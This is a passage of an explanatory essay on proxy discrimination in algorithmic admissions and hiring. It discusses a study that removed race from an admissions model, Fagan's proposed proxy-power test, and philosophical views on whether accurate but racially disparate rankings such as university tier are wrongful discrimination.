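|---|---|---|---|
| Underrepresented minorities in the top pool | 53% | 20% | 15% |
| Top pool actually admitted or waitlisted | 47% | 49% | 46% |

Minority students were 16% of all applicants. Removing race raised the average test score in the top pool from the 97.0th to the 97.8th percentile, or about 10 points on the SAT. Lee and colleagues conclude that the change reduced diversity without meaningfully improving academic merit.

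The averages somewhat understate the academic difference. The minority share fell by 33 points, so at least a third of the top pool must have changed. If exactly a third changed, and similar shares of each group submitted scores, the applicants who entered the pool scored about 2.4 percentile points higher than those who left, or perhaps 50 to 60 SAT points. That difference is still modest, and test scores are only one measure of merit. The other measure relies on decisions that staff made while they could consider race, so it cannot show which applicants would have done best at the university.

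Based on these figures, the original model also put around 65% of minority applicants in the top pool, compared with 11% of everyone else. Without race, those rates were about 25% and 19%. Some of the remaining difference may come from the omitted-variable effect, this time in minority applicants' favour. If past committees favoured minority applicants, a model without race will give extra weight to features that those applicants tend to share. In the invented pool, a 10-point preference for Black applicants would turn the HBCU's 5.6-point penalty into a 5.6-point bonus. A university that trains a model on decisions from before 2023 could therefore unintentionally preserve part of a preference that is now unlawful. The minority share fell further when the researchers removed other background features, which fits this explanation, but staff may also have favoured poorer applicants regardless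 of race.

Removing race also made individual results less stable. The researchers retrained each model 1,000 times on random resamples of the same data and measured each applicant's self-consistency, roughly the chance that two of these models would agree about them:

self-consistency = 1 − 2M₀M₁ / (M(M − 1))

Here M is the number of models, M₁ is the number that put the applicant in the top pool and M₀ is the number that did not. An applicant whom 975 of the 1,000 models place in the top pool scores about 0.95, the researchers' threshold for a consistent result. Removing race from the data raised the share of applicants below that threshold from 31% to 42% and lowered the share consistently in the top pool from 9% to 5%. The pool holds 20% of applicants, so without race about three quarters of its places went to people whose position depended on which records were in the training sample.

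Lee, Harvey and colleagues (2024) found in an earlier version of the work, *Algorithms for College Admissions Decision Support*, that this arbitrariness rose by 39% on average but fell slightly for Black applicants, because the models now left them out more consistently. The researchers acknowledge that they studied one university and had to assume that being read first improves an applicant's chances.

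### A proposed test for proxies

In *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions*, the law professor Frank Fagan proposes judging a model by its total proxy power, meaning how much race indirectly explains the outcome. Under his test, a university could not use a near-perfect substitute for race when other information would serve the same goal. Otherwise, it would have to choose the model with the least proxy power among equally good ones. Courts or lawmakers might eventually add a cap, perhaps 5%, below which they would ignore small differences.

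Fagan's example of a near-perfect substitute for race is a high school where almost every pupil is of one race. A model could use the school's name to make decisions partly by race, and a university that knew this and had test scores and grades available would struggle to justify using the name. The same reasoning would apply to the name of an HBCU where nearly all students are Black. It would be less certain to apply to an HBCU where a quarter of students are not Black, and it would not apply to a broad ranking tier.

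For most rankings, the comparison between models would matter most. A programme with good test scores would usually have to drop prestige under the test, while one that has only grades might be able to keep it. The test could even favour keeping prestige if dropping it would shift weight to a stronger proxy for race.

Measuring proxy power is the weak point. Fagan suggests one method, which is to add race to a model and see how much more of the variation in the outcome it explains. A smaller increase is supposed to mean less proxy power. But a model that already contains a perfect copy of race would explain no more when race is added, so it would get the best possible score. In the invented pool, adding race to a tier-only model of the biased committee's decisions explains about 1% more of the variation. Adding a perfect proxy first would reduce that to zero. The ban on near-perfect substitutes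 covers this extreme case but not a combination of several fairly strong proxies. Fagan warns that the measure needs care and mentions Pope and Sydnor's method as an alternative.

A court could also learn little about selection rates from the measure. Tier would pass easily when the target is job performance, as it did under Pope and Sydnor's method, even though the tier-only model has unequal selection rates.

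Other parts of the proposal would help applicants more. A university would have to state a measurable goal, such as completing the degree, because two models can't be compared without knowing their purpose. Applicants could then offer a rival model, and both sides would test their models on data neither had seen. Fagan suggests that the university announce its formula before the admissions season, or keep the same one for several years, so that it can't choose its class first and invent an innocent formula afterwards.

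The test would generally favour dropping a ranking that adds little, whatever the university's motive, because Fagan thinks the law should minimise indirect discrimination regardless of intent. Current law starts with intent. Fagan also assumed that the government could still enforce the Title VI effects rules, which the Justice and Education Departments have since abandoned. Unless a university's policy triggers strict scrutiny, no general federal rule now requires the university to use a fairer and equally accurate model, even if an applicant finds one.

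## Is it wrongful discrimination if nobody intends it and the ranking is accurate?

US law can treat an employer and a university differently for using the same ranking, even if the ranking affects their applicants in the same way. Legal scholars and philosophers disagree about whether either one morally wrongs anyone.

An employer has 204 jobs to fill from the invented pool of 1,000 applicants, in which group A is white and group B is Black. It knows only each applicant's university tier and has never thought about race. It believes, correctly, that 36% of top-tier applicants and 20% of the others would perform well, regardless of race, so it hires only from the top tier. It hires 23.5% of the white applicants and 7.8% of the Black ones.

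### Choosing a criterion because of race

On the intent view, using a neutral criterion is racial discrimination only if someone chose the criterion because of its link to race. The employer in the example did not choose the tier list for that reason, so it has not discriminated. The verdict would change if emails showed that managers had picked the list to limit the number of Black employees.

The law professor Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, connects the intent view to a dispute about the word "because". To discriminate is to treat someone worse because of a trait. On what the philosopher Lily Hu calls the reasons view, "because" refers to the reasons the decision-maker knowingly acted on. This fits the common belief that blame depends on what people meant to do.

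But unconscious bias is a problem for the reasons view. In one of Hellman's examples, a manager named Jack sincerely rejects race as a criterion but unconsciously sees a Black candidate as less qualified because of his race. Jack hires the white candidate. On the reasons view, this is not racial discrimination. Hellman prefers the causes view, on which a decision is racial discrimination if race caused it. The choice between these views matters a great deal for software because software has no reasons of its own. On the reasons view, a model could penalise every HBCU graduate without anyone having discriminated, as long as nobody designed it to.

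Alexander (1992), in *What Makes Wrongful Discrimination Wrong*, argues that discrimination is wrong in itself when it rests on a belief that some people have less moral worth than others. Using one trait as a proxy for another need not involve that belief, so whether it is wrong depends on its consequences. In a 1997 article summarised by Tschantz, Alexander and Kevin Cole argue that the law forbids even rational racial discrimination, partly to catch the irrational kind and partly because open use of race reinforces negative attitudes. Both reasons are weaker for a hidden proxy, which is often rational and does not change anyone's attitudes if nobody has noticed it.

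Alexander and Cole therefore hesitate to condemn a hidden proxy, but they are uneasy about rewarding ignorance. Once a school learns that its criterion works through race, they argue, continuing to use it is morally much like adopting it for that reason. That view could discourage an employer from auditing its model, a danger Daniel Westreich and James Grimmelmann raise about any test based on what an employer knows. In the example, an audit would show the employer that its tier list produces a racial gap, but not that the list works through race.

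### Why the ranking predicts performance

In *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, Prince and Schwarcz (2020) define proxy discrimination as a practice that disproportionately harms a protected group and is useful "at least in part" because it does so. Their definition does not require intent. Proxy discrimination can happen by accident if race predicts the target and a model that isn't given race finds a substitute for it.

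They illustrate the definition with a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a particular Facebook group. The group campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA gene variants, which raise the risk of some cancers. Members are more likely to have a family connection to those cancers, so membership predicts claims as a proxy for genetic risk. It is probably not a proxy for race, even though the higher prices fall mainly on Black customers, because it would predict claims equally well among people of the same race.

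University tier passes the same test in the hiring example. Tier predicts performance equally well within each racial group, so adding race to the model would not change the weight on tier. Prince and Schwarcz would presumably call the harm to Black applicants "merely fortuitous", as they do in the insurance case.

The answer is less clear if race also predicts performance. Suppose Black employees did 10 points worse than white employees from the same tier. In a model without race, the weight on tier would rise from 16 to 17.7 points, and about a tenth of that weight would come from tier's correlation with race. That seems enough to meet the condition "at least in part". But Hellman reads Prince and Schwarcz as requiring that a feature predict the target *only* because it correlates with the protected trait. On that reading, using tier would still not count as proxy discrimination. Prince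 and Schwarcz's Facebook example fits the stricter reading, since membership would probably stop predicting claims in a model that included genetic risk.

The remedy would depend on why Black employees did worse. If race stood in for something measurable, such as experience with a particular program, the employer could measure that directly. But the workplace might be the cause. Prince and Schwarcz suggest that men at Amazon may have been more productive than women because the company's culture favoured men. A model that learned such a difference would accurately predict the effects of the employer's own unfairness, and more data about applicants would not make it fairer.

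Hellman objects that Prince and Schwarcz's account misses a familiar case. Suppose a bank's algorithm uses zip codes to predict who will repay a loan, and as a result refuses many Black and Latino borrowers. Zip codes also reflect wealth and income, so they would still predict repayment in a model that included race. Under Prince and Schwarcz's account, zip code is therefore not a proxy for race, though many people would consider it a standard example.

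On the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson's historical account, a feature is a proxy if it picks out the people it does ultimately because of discrimination against their group. This would cover the zip code. It probably covers university rank too, given the exclusion of Black students from Southern universities and the underfunding of HBCUs, though a particular tier list might not qualify if its racial pattern came mostly from something else, such as where students preferred to live. But the account probably misses the Facebook group as a proxy for genetic risk, since people with that risk might seek each other out even in a society that had never mistreated them.

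### How much of the dispute is about words

Tschantz breaks the competing definitions of proxy discrimination into seven relationships between the feature, the protected characteristic and the model's output. Five of them hold for university tier in the example.

| Relationship | Does tier meet it? |
|---|---|
| Tier carries information about race | Yes, weakly |
| The employer uses tier | Yes |
| The employer does not use race | Yes |
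| Hiring rates differ by race | Yes |
| Using tier causes that difference | Yes |
| The employer uses tier because it cannot use race | No |
| The employer uses tier because tier carries information about race | No |

Two people could agree on every row and still disagree about whether tier is a proxy for race, because definitions of "proxy" differ. Kassam and Marino (2022), in *Algorithmic Racial Discrimination*, use "proxy discrimination" for discriminatory effects that arise without any information about race, which could cover the tier list. Prince and Schwarcz's definition depends on the last row. Gamal, in *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, calls the definition of a racial proxy "far from obvious". Tschantz finds no single correct definition and warns that a broad one would "disallow almost all classification", because nearly every useful feature is at least weakly related to race.

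Hellman accepts that people use "proxy" in several reasonable ways, but argues that agreeing on a definition doesn't settle the moral question of whether using a proxy for race deserves the same suspicion as using race itself. The answer depends on why race is suspect. Hellman thinks it is suspect because treating people differently by race is especially likely to demean them. On this view, using a proxy deserves the same suspicion if race is among the causes of the decision and using the proxy sends a similar message.

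On that view, software that marks down graduates of Wellesley, a well-known women's college, is using a proxy for sex, because excluding them means much the same as excluding women. Zip codes are harder to classify, since many people associate lending by neighbourhood with its racist history. A preference for applicants whose parents did not attend college is not a proxy for race, even if a university adopts it to admit more Black students. A broad university tier probably isn't one either, because few people would take "top-tier graduates only" as a comment about race. That could change if university tiers became widely known as a way to keep Black applicants out.

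### Acting on the effects of past injustice

Hellman's other argument applies even if a ranking is accurate and demeans nobody. *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice* (Hellman, 2017) revives the reasoning of a 1969 appeals court decision about a company whose seniority system effectively kept Black workers out of better-paid jobs. Under such a system, past exclusion still counts against workers after the employer has stopped excluding anyone. Similarly, a hiring rule based on university tier can make unequal schooling count against applicants long after they have left school.

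Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, argues that people have a moral reason not to compound an injustice. They do so when they treat the injustice or its immediate effects as a reason for a decision that makes the harm worse. A life insurer does this if it charges a woman more because her partner abused her, even though abuse does raise her risk of dying. An employer does it by rejecting an applicant whose skills are poor because her schools received an unjustly small share of resources. The moral problem remains even if the employer judged her skills correctly, so a more accurate model would not remove it.

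Making a victim of injustice worse off isn't enough to compound the injustice. In *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, Eidelson (2021) explains this with Hellman's example of a person who opens a business near a competitor weakened by a robbery. The newcomer adds to the harm, but compounds the injustice only if the robbery or its effects were a reason for opening there.

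In the hiring example, a Black applicant could make Aliyah's complaint if an underfunded school led to a low SAT score and then to a lower-ranked university, and so could a white applicant with the same history. A Black applicant who went to a good school and chose a lower-ranked university to stay near home might have no such complaint. Employers seldom know these histories, but Hellman thinks they should act on the best evidence they have, and that the moral reason is stronger the more likely injustice is to have played a part.

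Other reasons can outweigh the reason not to compound an injustice. Hellman accepts that this reason may help only candidates who are just slightly less qualified than their competitors. An employer who knows only each candidate's university tier has a substantial reason to use it, because it produces 24 more good hires than random selection. If the employer also has the work test from the earlier example, tier adds only three or four good hires, and avoiding further harm could reasonably justify ignoring tier.

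The argument also applies to much more than rankings. Someone who fails a work test because of unjustly poor schooling could make the same complaint as Aliyah. The test is easier to defend only because the employer has a stronger reason to use it. But Eidelson points out that the argument cannot explain what was wrong with the height rule for prison guards, because women's shorter average height isn't an injustice.

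Eidelson objects to accurate selection because of its future effects. When inequality follows racial lines, employers may start to treat race as a sign of skill. People who expect rejection then have less reason to acquire skills, which can make the stereotype come true. Segregated neighbourhoods and social networks concentrate the damage. Selecting the applicants who would perform best helps maintain this pattern, even if the selector makes no mistakes.

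Predicting performance from university tier can leave Black applicants with fewer jobs than they would get if the employer knew how everyone would perform. Black applicants are about 18% of the people in the pool who would perform well, so they would get about 18% of the jobs if an employer could identify those people and chose among them at random. Hiring by tier gives them under 8%, because relatively few of the strong Black applicants attended top-tier universities.

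On Eidelson's account, this is a social harm even if the employer has not wronged any particular applicant. The objection would be just as strong if the pattern had arisen innocently, but it depends on whether changing the rule would help. Dropping university tier might make the pattern worse if it led the employer to hire Black applicants who soon failed and lost their jobs.

### What a selector owes applicants

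Many employers would reply that they owe applicants an accurate prediction of job performance, and that repairing unequal schooling is somebody else's responsibility. An employer did not run the schools and usually can't tell whose record reflects an injustice. If it hires a weaker candidate to make up for an injustice, a stronger candidate who did nothing wrong loses the job, and customers or patients may get worse service. A government, by contrast, can improve schools and spread the cost across all taxpayers. Hellman concedes part of this argument. If only one insurer charged abuse victims ordinary rates, it could lose customers to its competitors, so Hellman notes that a law binding all insurers might be necessary.

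Lippert-Rasmussen's *Indirect Discrimination Is Not Necessarily Unjust* also argues that a disadvantage in getting one benefit, such as a job, need not be unjust if the overall distribution of benefits and burdens is just. Justice also concerns individuals, and comparisons of group averages ignore differences within each group. For example, dropping the tier list could help a Black applicant from a wealthy family at the expense of a white applicant from a poor one. Lippert-Rasmussen adds that indirect discrimination would always be unjust only if justice required strict equality. Strict equality faces the objection that it can favour making some people worse off without helping anyone.

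The argument about the overall distribution helps the employer only a little, because its defence already accepts that schooling is unequal and needs repair. The point about individuals is stronger, but it raises a problem for the tier list. About 64% of the top-tier hires would not perform well, while the employer rejects every strong candidate from outside the top tier. Among applicants who would do the job well, it hires 34% of the white applicants and 13% of the Black applicants. An applicant from a little-known university could fairly complain that the employer has judged other graduates of similar universities instead of judging the applicant.

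Every prediction, however, relies on group averages. Even the work test only places an applicant in the group of people who passed, about 44% of whom would not perform well. *The Proxy Problem* (Sloan and Warner, 2019) explains that developers use proxies when what they want to know is impossible or too expensive to observe. So tier cannot be unfair just because it uses an average. But averages differ in how much they reveal and in how closely they relate to what the applicant has done. A work test records the applicant's own work, whereas a university's rank mostly describes the institution.

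The duty to judge accurately can therefore count against using rank. An employer that could afford the work test but relied on tier would make far fewer good hires, and so fail by its own standard. It would also fail if its tier list predicted only managers' past decisions and not performance. Pauline Kim, a law professor, adds that algorithms do not uncover "some objective truth about merit", because they reflect their creators' choices. An employer's choice of which kinds of performance to measure can affect how much a prestigious degree seems to matter.

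A more basic problem is that a duty of accuracy alone would sometimes permit using race. If Black employees really performed 10 points worse than white employees from the same tier, adding race would make the model more accurate. Most defenders of merit would still reject doing so, so they need another principle. They might say that using race demeans people, reinforces stereotypes or compounds past injustice, but they would then have to explain why the same objection does not apply to using a university's rank.

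### Tier, an HBCU's name and grades

Using an HBCU's name in a model can lead to a different verdict from using university tier. Suppose Black employees performed 10 points worse than white employees from the same tier, so a model that wasn't given race learned a 5.6-point penalty for the HBCU in the pool. The table compares this penalty with the original tier list and with grades that predict performance equally well for both groups.

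| Basis for objecting | University tier | HBCU's name | Grade average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | No objection | No objection | No objection |
| Prediction through race | No objection | Objection | No objection |
| History of discrimination | Probable objection | Probable objection | Possible objection |
| Demeaning message | Probably no objection | Probable objection | No objection |
| Compounding injustice | Objection for some applicants | Objection if injustice explains the worse results | Objection for some applicants |
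| Racial pattern of inequality | Strong objection | Weak objection | Weak objection |
| Inaccurate judgement | Objection if better evidence is available | Objection if the records are biased | Objection if better evidence is available |

The whole penalty on the HBCU's name comes from race, so it meets even the strict reading of Prince and Schwarcz's definition. It also resembles the Wellesley case, because the public knows HBCUs as historically Black. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) reports that the EU's Court of Justice has regarded pregnancy and sex as "inextricably linked". Attending an HBCU is less closely tied to race, because not all HBCU students are Black. The penalty affects only 12 of the 1,000 applicants, so it adds much less to the overall racial pattern than the tier list does.

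Grades are usually better evidence than rank of what an applicant has done, but unequal schooling can affect them too. The argument about compounding injustice therefore does not clearly distinguish grades from rank. Eidelson's argument does distinguish them in this pool, because the two groups' grades are almost equal.

Many of these disagreements would matter less in practice if the employer could afford the work test, which produces more good hires and a much smaller racial gap than the tier list. People who care most about accuracy and people who care most about past injustice could both prefer the test. They might still disagree about whether to put top-tier applicants first among those who pass.
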